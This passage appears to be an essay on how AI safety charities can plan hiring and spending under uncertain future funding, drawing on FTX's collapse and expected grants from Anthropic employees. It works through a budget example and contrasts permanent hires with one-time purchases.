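Charities face a different decision from donors because they may have to dismiss staff if the money doesn't come. In 2022, some people left their jobs to start AI safety projects when the FTX Future Fund seemed to have doubled the money available. After FTX collapsed, more people were competing for less money. In a 2026 discussion of Anthropic's coming wealth on an effective altruism forum, an employee of the company warned that a listing wasn't certain. Another commenter, recalling FTX, advised caution about any career decision that depended on a listing and would be hard to reverse. The listing has since happened, but the same advice applies to decisions that depend on gifts nobody has made yet.

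Suppose an institute that spends $10 million a year gets an extra $10 million at the start of 2027. If it immediately hires permanent staff who cost another $10 million a year, the gift runs out at the start of 2028, about when large grants from Anthropic employees may become common. If those grants came six months late, the institute would have to lay off staff. If it instead hires staff who cost $4 million a year and makes a one-time purchase of $2 million in computing time, the gift lasts until the start of 2029. By then it should be clear how quickly employees' funds are making grants and whether the co-founders have transferred any shares.

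Slower hiring delays AI safety work that may be most useful in the next few years, and short contracts deter some of the experienced researchers the field most needs. Funders can reduce both problems by committing money for longer, as Coefficient did with its two-year grant to Redwood and its three-year grant to Epoch. A director with three years of signed funding can offer permanent jobs. If a director has heard that Anthropic's staff are generous but has no signed funding, they should start with steps that are easy to abandon, such as drawing up a hiring plan or testing a larger project for six months.
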